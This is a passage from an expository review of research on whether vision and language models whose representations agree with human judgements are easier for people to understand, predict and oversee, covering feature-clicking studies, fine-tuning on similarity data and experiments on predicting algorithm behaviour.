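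Locality can help people by narrowing down what a feature might represent. If a heatmap highlights only a bird's beak, the viewer knows what to look for, but if it covers the bird, the branch and half the sky, the viewer has to guess what those areas have in common. Locality can help in this way even if the model and the viewer share no categories.

Because the index ignores position, the researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, which reflects whether the active pixels form groups. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score better on all three measures, but the correlation was significant only for consensus. Locality and the click scores aren't fully independent, because both were measured using similar heatmaps. Consensus doesn't have this problem, and it correlated with locality at 0.82 (p = 0.048).

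The study can't separate locality from coarse agreement. Plausibility correlates at 0.99 with locality and at 0.85 with coarse agreement, so locality and coarse agreement must also correlate with each other, at somewhere between about 0.75 and 0.92. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two may vary together across models. With that much overlap, six cases are too few to show which one matters.

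CLIP and ViT-B have almost the same coarse agreement, but ViT-B scores 6.3 points higher on clicks. DINOv3 matches CLIP on clicks although its coarse agreement is 7.4 points lower, and its developers trained it to have more local features. Something other than coarse agreement must be contributing to these click scores, and locality is a plausible candidate. But Zimmermann and colleagues tested a related idea within models and found that units with sharply localised activity weren't reliably easier to understand. They looked at single units rather than sparse-autoencoder features, so their result doesn't rule locality out.

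Training could also be a common cause. ViT-B and ViT-S learned to sort photographs into named categories, which might make their features local, easy to name and arranged in human categories. The study also used ImageNet photographs and chose the features that mattered most for ImageNet labels. To separate these explanations, researchers would need models that differ in coarse agreement but have equal locality, and models that differ in locality but have equal coarse agreement.

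### Confidence without understanding

People's confidence was a poor guide to which models they understood. It was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, although DINOv2 came last on clicks and consensus and second to last on plausibility. Confidence averaged 3.61 for ViT-B, which came first on clicks and consensus. Across the six models, the correlation between confidence and click scores was 0.04.

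That near-zero figure depends heavily on DINOv2. Among the other five models, confidence and click scores correlate at 0.83. The averages also differ little, from 3.38 for SigLIP to 3.68. The data therefore show that one widely used model can seem clearer than it is, but not that people's confidence is generally worthless. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people were usually right more often when they were more confident, at least when the explanations were real photographs. People may therefore judge fairly well which features of one model they understand and still misjudge which of two models is easier to understand.

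A misleading model of this kind is a practical risk for an overseer. If a hospital chose between two systems by asking doctors which one's explanations felt clearer, it could pick the system the doctors understood less. It would be better to choose using a short test in which the doctors predict where each system's features respond.

### From a feature to a model

In the clicking task, people predicted where one feature responds, but an overseer needs to predict the model's answer, which depends on many features. The autoencoder describes each patch of a photograph with up to 38 active features, and most of the models divide a photograph into 196 patches. The features also reproduce only part of the variation in the models' encodings, from 71 percent (ViT-S) to 90 percent (SigLIP).

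The features depend partly on the autoencoder used to extract them. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the new set. Limiting the analysis to the stable features changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, so the comparison between models still holds. But an overseer who has learned what a feature means may have learned part of only one of several possible descriptions of the model.

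In the dermatology example, suppose a doctor studies a feature's heatmaps and correctly concludes that it responds to rulers. They can now find the feature in any new photograph, but they still don't know whether it pushes the software towards a diagnosis of melanoma, how strongly, or whether other features cancel it out. They would need a test to find that out, and because they understand the feature, they know which one to run. They could cover the ruler, or compare similar moles with and without one, and see whether the software's answer changes.

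The choice of photographs may also favour coarse agreement. The experiment used one photograph from each of 559 broad classes, so people rarely had to understand what distinguishes two members of the same class. In a model with good coarse agreement, a feature that separates skin from fabric might be easy to understand, but the doctor's difficult decisions depend on features that separate one mole from another. Repeating the experiment with 559 photographs of skin lesions, and dermatologists as participants, could show that a different grain of agreement goes with features people can understand.

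*Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether it helps people fix unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms and predict problems before they occur. The six-model study tested none of these. Its participants never saw a model's answer, so they had nothing to correct and no advice to accept or reject. Colin and colleagues warn that their scores are not evidence of safety, and that a model with understandable features can still fail in new conditions. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, a position paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), adds that researchers have to measure whether the people who rely on a model can understand it, because they can't infer it. Researchers also have to measure whether understanding a model's features helps people oversee the model.

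## Fine-tuning experiments that raise agreement

The six models in the clicking experiment differ in their training photographs and goals as well as in their agreement with people, and only some were also trained on captions. Any of these training differences could explain why people understood some models better. A researcher can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a single model (training it further) on human similarity judgements. The original and tuned versions share an architecture and earlier training, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the extra training.

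A fine-tuning experiment shows the effect of the extra training, which isn't necessarily the effect of greater agreement. Training on human similarity judgements also exposes the model to new pictures, and it may change the model's accuracy or make its features more local. A good experiment therefore needs a control model that gets the same amount of training on similar pictures, but without the human judgements.

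### How AligNet works

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a method for giving vision models the broad structure of human similarity judgements. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, since THINGS has only one photograph of each object. The researchers therefore trained a teacher model to imitate people's similarity judgements of THINGS photographs, then used its judgements of other photographs to train student models.

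The teacher is a refitted version of SigLIP So400m, which represents an image as a list x of 1,152 numbers. Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced x with Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, and chose W and b to minimise

mismatch with people + λ × ‖W − cI‖².

Here I is the table that leaves every representation unchanged, c is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second term penalises anything other than a uniform stretch, which helps each image keep its nearest neighbours, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The teacher therefore gets its broad structure largely from people and much of its fine structure from SigLIP.

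To measure the mismatch, the researchers used probabilities instead of single choices. Most THINGS triplets have an answer from only one person, which can't show how divided people would be. The researchers used a statistical model of all the choices to estimate how likely people were to give each answer, then fitted the teacher to those estimates. This raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.

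Next, they used the teacher's representations to sort the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible answer. They then trained seven students to reproduce these probabilities. The loss for one triplet is

Σ q ln(q ÷ s),

where q is the teacher's probability for an answer, s is the student's, and the sum covers the three possible answers. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.20, and one with 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 has a loss of 0.007. A student that put all its probability on the most likely answer would have a very large loss, so the training rewards being unsure where the teacher is unsure.

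A further penalty keeps each student's weights close to their original values to preserve what the student had already learned. This procedure changes the student itself, unlike refitting for a benchmark, so an overseer would work with the new representations.

### What changed in the tuned models

On coarse Levels triplets, the tuned students agreed with the majority of people 66 to 69 percent of the time, compared with about 35 to 57 percent for the untuned models. The gains on fine triplets were smaller. The tuned students scored 59 to 63 percent, and DINOv1, the best model before tuning, stayed at 62.9 percent. At class boundaries, CapPa rose from 70 to about 93 percent, while ViT-L was already at that level before tuning.

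After tuning, the students' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. An overseer who expects a model to be unsure where they are unsure would therefore be right more often, though a correlation of 0.5 still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The measure only covers uncertainty about which picture is the odd one out, so a model could be unsure about the same triplets as a doctor and still be overconfident about a diagnosis.

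Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how much of the increase in agreement came from human judgements by training a control version of each student with the original SigLIP as the teacher, not refitted to those judgements. The table shows correlations with the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected, averaged over the seven students.

| Ratings | Untuned | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
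| Across broad categories | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Within one category | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The human judgements added 0.27 to the correlation across categories but only 0.04 within them, so most of the gain in fine agreement came from SigLIP and the extra training. The AligNet and control versions therefore differ mainly in coarse agreement, which makes them useful for studying grain. When people judged triplets on which an AligNet model and a control model gave different answers, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

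Tuning moved the models' representations of photographs from the same basic category closer together and pushed those from different superordinate categories apart. In ViT-B, for example, representations of lizards moved away from those of plants and fruits and towards those of other animals. The tuned models also became much more similar to each other, so what someone learns about one model's groupings should apply better to another's.

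The tuned models also did better on several practical tests. In one-shot classification, where a model gets a single labelled picture of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pets rose to 2.7 times its original level. All the models improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify. They also improved on tests where the photographs show different subgroups of a class from those used in training.

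One-shot classification is the test closest to correction by an overseer, who may have only one example to offer. But the examples came from existing datasets, and nobody had to choose them or anticipate their effect. These gains are measured against the untuned models, so part of the improvement may come from SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test whether people could predict, correct or rely on the tuned models any better.

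### Tuning on different kinds of judgement

Sundaram and colleagues had already compared the effects of tuning on several kinds of similarity judgement in 2024. They began with NIGHTS. If d₁ is a model's distance from the reference picture to the variant people chose, and d₂ is its distance to the other variant, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (d₂ − d₁)).

If the picture people chose is at a distance of 0.30 and the other is at 0.32, the model already ranks them as people do, but the loss is still 0.03. The loss falls to zero when the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

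Fine-tuning improved counting on 35 of 36 measures across six models. On one set of artificial scenes, DINOv2's average error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. The models also got better at matching customers' photographs of clothes to shop pictures. DINOv2's top match was correct 9.0 percent of the time, up from 6.0 percent. DINO and DINOv2 improved on 16 of 20 measures of segmentation (outlining objects) and 27 of 36 measures of depth estimation.

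Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of four sources to see whether the kind of judgement mattered. The sources were NIGHTS, THINGS, ImageNet triplets labelled only by class, and BAPPS, a dataset of judgements about small image patches with distortions such as blur. NIGHTS helped most with counting, retrieval, segmentation and depth. In the counting and retrieval tests, BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference, while THINGS made results worse overall. The amount of extra training alone can't explain the advantage of NIGHTS, since it was the same for all four versions.

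Tuning on NIGHTS helped with some tasks but made the models worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that fine-grained classification suffered because the tuning rewards a model for placing images with similar layouts close together. Images that look alike may belong to different categories, such as two species of bird in the same pose. If this is right, fine perceptual agreement can work against the fine distinctions an overseer needs. A model tuned this way might place a melanoma closer to a harmless mole photographed at the same angle than to another melanoma.

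The poor results with THINGS seem to contradict those of AligNet, whose teacher learned from the same dataset, but the methods differed. Sundaram and colleagues trained directly on a small sample of human choices about 1,854 photographs, while AligNet used ten million triplets drawn from more than a million photographs. AligNet also used probabilities and penalised large changes to the original weights. The tests differed too, and broad categories matter more for recognising a new subgroup of dogs than for counting objects. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that coarse training is harmful, and it may be due more to how the judgements were used than to their grain.

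### Tuning DINOv2 and testing people

The 2026 workshop study by Colin and colleagues is the only one of these experiments that tested how well people understood a tuned model. It compared a version of DINOv2 that Fu and colleagues had tuned on NIGHTS with the original DINOv2 and DINOv3. Participants did the clicking task. The analysis covered 119 of the 162 people recruited and 1,677 trials per model.

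| Model | Median click score | Agreement on NIGHTS | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

The tuned model scored significantly higher than both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. The differences were concentrated among the features that mattered most for each model's classifications, which are probably the ones an overseer would most want to understand.

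However, classification became less accurate after tuning. A simple classifier trained on each model's representations made about 160 errors per 1,000 photographs with the original representations and 230 with the tuned ones. Someone overseeing the tuned system would have to catch 70 of those 230 errors, or about 30 percent, to match the original system without oversight. The click scores don't show whether understanding the features would help a person catch that many.

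Models may often lose accuracy when developers tune them towards human data. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) tuned five vision models on brain recordings and found slightly better agreement with brain activity and slightly lower task accuracy in each. For ViT-S, agreement rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. But AligNet's gains in one-shot learning and robustness suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the method. The order of training could also matter. *Beginning with You* (2025) trained the image half of a CLIP model on NIGHTS for 32 rounds before the usual training on images and text.

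### Why the comparison and the experiment disagree

Training on fine judgements made DINOv2's features easier to understand, yet fine agreement did not predict understanding across the six models. The restricted range of the comparison partly explains this difference. Across the six models in Colin and colleagues' scores, the click score falls by about 1.4 points for each additional point of NIGHTS agreement. Tuning DINOv2 raised its click score by 15.6 points and its NIGHTS agreement by 8.7, a gain of about 1.8 points of click score per point of agreement.

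These slopes have opposite signs, but the estimate from the six models is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5.9 to 3.0, which includes the experiment's slope of 1.8, so the six-model comparison cannot rule out an effect as large as the experiment's. The tuned DINOv2 also scores 7.7 points above the best of the six models on NIGHTS, well outside their narrow range.

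The workshop study did not include a version of DINOv2 tuned on other triplets, so some of the improvement after tuning could come from extra training of any kind. Versions tuned on BAPPS or on ImageNet classes, like those Sundaram and colleagues made, would be suitable controls.

Locality is the most plausible explanation so far. It was the strongest predictor of click scores across the six models, and the tuned DINOv2's features looked more confined to small regions than those of either other model. Colin and colleagues suggest that this could also explain the loss of accuracy, because the features seem to use less of the surrounding scene. But they based this on inspecting the images and reported no locality score for the tuned model. The evidence from DINOv3, which has more local features, is also weak, because its advantage over DINOv2 was not significant in this study.

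If locality explains why understanding improved, the fine judgements helped only indirectly. Developers might get the same benefit by training directly for locality, perhaps without losing accuracy. People would find the features more easily, but they wouldn't necessarily share more of the model's categories.

Another possible explanation is that training on NIGHTS also improved coarse agreement, which the workshop study didn't measure. Across the six models, click score was about 1.1 points higher for each additional point of coarse agreement on THINGS. At that rate, a click-score gain of 15.6 points would require about 14 more points of agreement, taking DINOv2 from 41.9 to 56 percent, well above the six models' maximum of 50.7. Even at a slope of 2.1, the upper end of the confidence interval, the gain would require more than 7 points. A change in coarse agreement could have contributed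 to the gain, but probably doesn't explain all of it. Researchers could check this without new participants by scoring the tuned model on THINGS.

The features may also have become easier to find because they became simpler. Colin and colleagues describe them as less visually rich, and a feature that responds to one plain texture is easier to locate than one that responds to a combination of shape, texture and setting. A higher click score would then partly reflect an easier task. Asking people to predict the tuned model's classifications would show whether they also understood the model better.

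The experiment shows that a model tuned on fine judgements can have features that people locate more easily, so it counts against dismissing fine agreement because of the six-model comparison. It doesn't show that fine agreement matters more than coarse agreement, because nobody has run the same test on a model tuned on coarse judgements. Colin and colleagues propose training on coarse judgements in the six-model study, where they call odd-one-out judgements a promising way to make features easier to understand.

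### The missing experiment

To compare the grains directly, researchers would have to tune a separate copy of the same model at each grain and test overseers on all of them. They could make four versions of DINOv2, for example.

| Version | Coarse triplets labelled by | Fine triplets labelled by |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The original model | The original model |
| Coarse | People | The original model |
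| Fine | The original model | People |
| Both | People | People |

All four versions would use the same photographs, loss and amount of training. Labelling triplets with the original model's answers should help preserve its structure at that grain, but the researchers would still have to check. Before testing people, they should score each version on coarse agreement, fine agreement, locality and accuracy. If the coarse version's features were also much more local, for instance, a difference in people's performance would be hard to interpret.

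The fine judgements should include conceptual as well as perceptual ones, since NIGHTS mostly covers layout and appearance. A study of skin lesions could ask dermatologists which of two moles is more like a third in the respects that matter for diagnosis. Comparing their answers with judgements of overall appearance would show whether the content of fine agreement matters as well as its scale.

Besides tuning, the choice of training classes can also change coarse agreement. To test whether human-like content makes a model easier to oversee, researchers could compare two of Mehta and Bonner's networks, one trained on broad classes derived from learned features and the other on equally broad classes derived from raw pixels. These networks probably differ from each other more than tuned copies of one model do.

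Participants would need to do an overseer's tasks as well as the clicking task. They could study a model version's answers to some photographs and predict its answers to others. They could also correct an error by supplying a labelled picture, then say which other answers they expect to change. Or they could decide when to accept or override the model's advice.

Differences in accuracy would complicate the scoring. A person who always predicts that the model will be right would succeed 84 percent of the time with a model as accurate as the original DINOv2, but 77 percent with one as accurate as the tuned version. The tuned model would therefore seem 7 points less predictable even to a person who knew nothing about either model. Choosing test photographs so that each version is right on half of them would remove this difference, because always predicting success would then work 50 percent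 of the time for every version.

Such a study need not be very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 65 percent correct predictions, researchers would need about 1,470 independent predictions for each version, or 37 people making 40 predictions each. In practice they would need more people, because one person's predictions are correlated. Including both experts and novices would cost more but would test the prediction that only experts gain from finer agreement in their domain. Researchers should state in advance which version they expect to help which group on which task.

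Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their tuned models, including a DINOv2, so researchers could already run the clicking task on it and compare its scores with those of the original DINOv2 and the NIGHTS-tuned version. A control version trained with the original SigLIP as its teacher would help show how much of any improvement came from the human judgements.

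## Experiments on predicting what a system will do

None of the fine-tuning experiments gave people an overseer's task. Other researchers have tested one such task, prediction, by showing people some of a system's behaviour and asking what it will do next. They didn't score the systems' representations for coarse or fine agreement, so any conclusion about grain has to be inferred from which systems, and which answers, people could predict.

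### Guessing how an algorithm ranks posts

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the United States tried to work out how an algorithm ordered a social media feed. Each participant saw the results of one of 25 algorithms. They first looked at a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, six that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and could add more. Each post showed its text, its date and its numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants then predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher in each of ten new pairs, and learned whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, on which guessing would give 50 percent.

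The researchers propose that people can predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it meets three conditions. The concept behind it has to come to mind easily in that setting (availability), the concept has to form a single idea (compactness), and the person and the algorithm have to apply it alike (alignment). The algorithm's complexity shouldn't matter. A neural network that detects toxic posts can meet all three conditions, while a simple count of first-person pronouns fails availability because few readers would think of it.

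| The algorithm ranks posts by | Comes to mind easily | One idea | Applied alike | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes | Within 10 points of guessing |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | Within 10 points of guessing |
| Likes, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No | Just over 60% |
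| How factual a post sounds, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No | Within 10 points of guessing |

Participants predicted correctly 85 percent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time for the other 20. They predicted even the least predictable of the five more accurately (79.6 percent) than the most predictable of the others (61.6 percent).

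To test whether the conditions have to hold together, Popowski and colleagues fitted a regression to the log odds of a correct prediction, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of being right. For an algorithm that meets none of the conditions, the log odds are −0.07, or a probability of 48 percent. Adding the separate effects of the three conditions and the effects of each pair raises the log odds to only 0.30, or 57 percent. The three-way interaction, which is the extra effect of meeting all three conditions at once, adds another 1.83, bringing the log odds to 2.12, or 89 percent for a typical participant. No other effect was statistically significant. Popowski and colleagues report that meeting all three conditions rather than none multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2, but this figure includes only the three-way interaction. With the other effects included, the odds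 are about nine times as high.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, because someone who has thought of the right concept and applies it exactly as the algorithm does will almost always predict correctly. The experiment also shows how often people find the concept from a few dozen posts, and how easily disagreement about individual posts stops them.

The sharp gap between the two groups also depends on which algorithms the researchers chose, and they used their own judgement to decide which conditions each one met. An earlier version of the study included an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers had classed it as failing compactness, but people predicted it significantly better than chance, contrary to the hypothesis. They left it out of the new version, partly because an algorithm with two ingredients was a borderline case. A study with more borderline cases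 might find a gradual decline in accuracy instead of a gap.

### Broad concepts and individual posts

Availability and compactness concern whether a person and an algorithm share a concept, while alignment concerns whether they agree on which posts fit it. Sharing a concept was not enough for participants to predict the algorithm well. Most knew what likes are and what makes a post sound factual, but they predicted poorly when the researchers had swapped some posts at random. They also did poorly with two classifiers that were meant to detect caring and achievement but often misjudged political posts.

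Random swaps make some pairs impossible for anyone to predict, but that probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If half of all posts were in random places in the ranking by likes, someone who always picked the post with more likes would be right every time in the quarter of test pairs where both posts were in their proper places, about 94 percent of the time in the half where one was out of place, and half the time in the quarter where both were. That person would be right 84 percent of the time overall. Even with four posts in five out of place, the figure would be 66 percent, which is still better than the participants did. The noise seems to have kept many people from adopting the right theory, or made them abandon it. One participant first thought, essentially correctly, that the noisy factual algorithm separated news from opinion, but then gave up on the idea.

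Precise agreement on an unfamiliar concept was not enough for prediction either. Anyone who knew that an algorithm ranked posts by their share of commas could apply the rule exactly, but hardly anyone thought of it. The same was true of ranking by the share of odd digits in the numbers of likes and views. The results therefore suggest that neither a shared broad concept nor agreement on individual cases is sufficient for prediction.

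"Fine" has a looser sense here than agreement about close neighbours. Every test pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so participants had to tell a very toxic post from a harmless one but never had to judge which of two moderately toxic posts was worse. In the clinic example, this is like telling an obvious melanoma from an ordinary mole. The experiment shows that disagreement about individual cases can ruin prediction even when the cases are far apart, but it does not test how much agreement people need for close calls.

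The three conditions also depend on who is predicting. Popowski and colleagues expect most people to have trouble predicting an algorithm that separates American crows from common ravens, because most people, unlike ornithologists, don't have that distinction in mind. Research on birdwatchers supports this expectation, but this experiment didn't test it, because the researchers classified the algorithms for the general public.

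### Correct predictions from wrong theories

After the test, participants described how they thought their algorithm worked, and two researchers rated each description from 0 (no match with the real rule) to 3 (a complete match). People whose descriptions matched completely had predicted 97.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 55 percent for those with no match, so people who worked out the rule had little trouble applying it.

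Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a strong or complete match. Of these, 125 were among the roughly 250 people whose algorithm met all three conditions, about half of that group (the paper reports 61 percent, which doesn't match its counts). Many of the others must have predicted well from a theory that was at least partly wrong.

They could do so because many features of the posts were correlated. In the test pairs, the post with more likes always had more retweets too, so someone who thought an algorithm ranked by retweets when it ranked by likes would still predict every pair correctly. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85 percent of pairs. One participant, predicting an algorithm that used likes, retweets and views, ranked the shorter post higher and was right 87 percent of the time. Two others made almost perfect predictions about an algorithm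 that counted first-person pronouns by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old.

These people made the same kind of mistake as the image model that used snow to recognise wolves. Their theories worked because of correlations in the particular posts they saw. In a follow-up to the earlier version, Popowski and colleagues chose posts without such correlations, and people's predictions got worse. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can predict what its software will do should therefore test them on cases that break the usual patterns, such as melanomas photographed without a ruler.

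### From one answer to the next

Participants in the feed experiment saw dozens of examples of a single behaviour, but people who use a language model often have to judge from a few answers how it will do on quite different questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these judgements the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them whether it had answered another question correctly and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

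For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. The final dataset has 18,972 examples. On new pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which ones changed people's estimates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler predictor, which used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task, scored 0.69.

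The difference suggests that people use more than the subject's name when they generalise. Some of what they use could be coarse, such as the link between chemistry and metabolism, which belong to different tasks, and some could be fine, such as how alike two logic puzzles are. The scores don't separate the two.

Some of the failures were fine-grained. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing which position after players on a soccer team traded places. People became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with the same players and almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. In another example, the model correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to say which of two simple actions was clearly wrong, though a person who could answer the Hume question would almost certainly get this one right.

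Vafa and colleagues also reported that more capable models can mislead people more when mistakes are costly. They scored each expectation as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimated belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the total by the highest score possible. Someone who uses a model only when at least 50 percent sure of it has an α of 1, and someone who wants to be 99 percent sure has an α of 99. Of eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379).

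The second result is weak evidence that greater capability makes things worse. With an α of 99, nearly all the weight is on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4 a roughly 0.62 chance of correctly answering the questions it fails. For Alpaca, a much weaker model with the best score at that threshold, the chance is about 0.61. The difference is only about one percentage point, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The more striking finding is that the estimated beliefs were so high for both models on questions they got wrong.

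In a smaller test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, people were better at judging which questions another person would answer correctly than which ones a language model would.

### Easy for people, hard for a model

One reason for that difference is that people have a good idea of what other people find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people project human difficulty onto AI systems. In their model, success becomes more likely with ability and less likely with difficulty. Suppose an able student solves 95 percent of easy problems and 70 percent of hard ones, a weak student solves 60 and 20 percent, and a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be either. If the new student fails an easy problem, the teacher should be 89 percent sure that the student is weak, because a weak student is eight times as likely as an able one to fail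 it (40 ÷ 5). If the problem was hard, the teacher should be only 73 percent sure, because a weak student is just 2.7 times as likely to fail it (80 ÷ 30).

This reasoning is sound for students but misleading for a system whose failures don't follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a group of people 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82 percent and people 67 percent, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Other participants then predicted the results. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, these participants lowered their forecast by 6.5 points for a randomly chosen person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They should hardly have lowered it for ChatGPT at all. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

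A more recent study, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), found similar differences in Japanese quizzes. In one example, 67 percent of people gave the correct answer, "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". Systems based on language models get more than 90 percent of questions right in one Japanese quiz competition, but a system with high overall accuracy may still make errors people don't expect.

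Projection can persist even when people see many results. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to assign 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system, and showed them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. If the two kinds were equally common, this would succeed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 66 percent for giving the AI every problem.

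When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a black box, only 15 percent did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55 to 73 percent. The system performed the same in both cases. Developers may therefore be able to improve people's predictions by making a system seem less human, without changing its representations.

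People seem to project their own sense of similarity onto AI, as well as their sense of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. They compared wrong answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. In their invented example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are both useless, but the first is much closer to the question. Parents' expectations of the chatbot fell 80 percent further after they saw the less reasonable mistakes than after they saw the more reasonable ones. Parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles (39 percent, compared with 49 percent).

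Dreyfuss and Raux regard this reaction as a mistake because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the experiment used only one chatbot. If chatbots that make strange mistakes tend to be worse in general, the parents' inference was reasonable, even though it was wrong about Dewey.

### Choices without a right answer

Many decisions that people might delegate have no single correct answer, because the best choice depends on the person. In an experiment run in January 2025 for *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made choices in nine economic problems and then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this. They saw its instructions but none of its choices, so the experiment measured what people assume before they have any evidence.

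In one problem, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. He and colleagues measured the accuracy of such predictions as

r = 1 − |P − Y| ÷ (|P − Y| + |P − X|),

where P is the average prediction, Y the chatbot's average choice and X the average choice of the participants. A score of 1 means that people predicted the chatbot perfectly, and 0 means that they predicted it would choose as people do. For the gift, r is 1 − 17.3 ÷ 21.7, or 0.20. Scores in the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

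The measure makes people look slightly better at predicting than they are, because it ignores the direction of the error. In a gamble with a 35 percent chance of tripling the stake, people bet an average of 32 of their 100 tokens and the chatbot bet 12. They predicted that it would bet 36, which is further from its actual bet than their own average, yet that prediction still scores 0.15.

Participants' predictions also varied with their own choices. For each extra token a participant gave to the stranger, they predicted that the chatbot would give about 0.35 more. Generous participants also predicted a more generous chatbot in a version of the problem they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Their choices about gambling were much less closely related to those predictions. People who had used generative AI more did not predict its choices more accurately.

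When another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants, their own choices affected their predictions about as much. But their average predictions were much more accurate, because the people they were predicting resembled them. Whether it works to start from one's own choices therefore depends on the system being predicted.

### One ability or several

An overseer also needs to know where a system is strong and where it is weak. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people learn this. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system, and two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI systems and the other people for accuracy on each topic.

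Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they themselves did, but another person to get only 0.8 more. With feedback, participants changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but the estimates didn't settle at the true scores. After 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. They also expected the less accurate systems to score about as well as they themselves did, although those systems scored about 3 points lower than the average participant.

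To test whether people distinguish between topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains each score by the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to participants' estimated scores in two versions, one with a single ability for the system and one with a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted participants' later estimates better, so people noticed that a system can be better at one topic than another. But they expected an AI's abilities across topics to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, although the real correlations were similar. Even after feedback, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the system's overall average.

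This coarse picture of competence could miss the failures that matter most. A doctor who sees that a system is right about most skin conditions might assume it is nearly as good with a rare one. Sharing the system's categories would not by itself correct that assumption, because two systems with the same categories can have different weaknesses.

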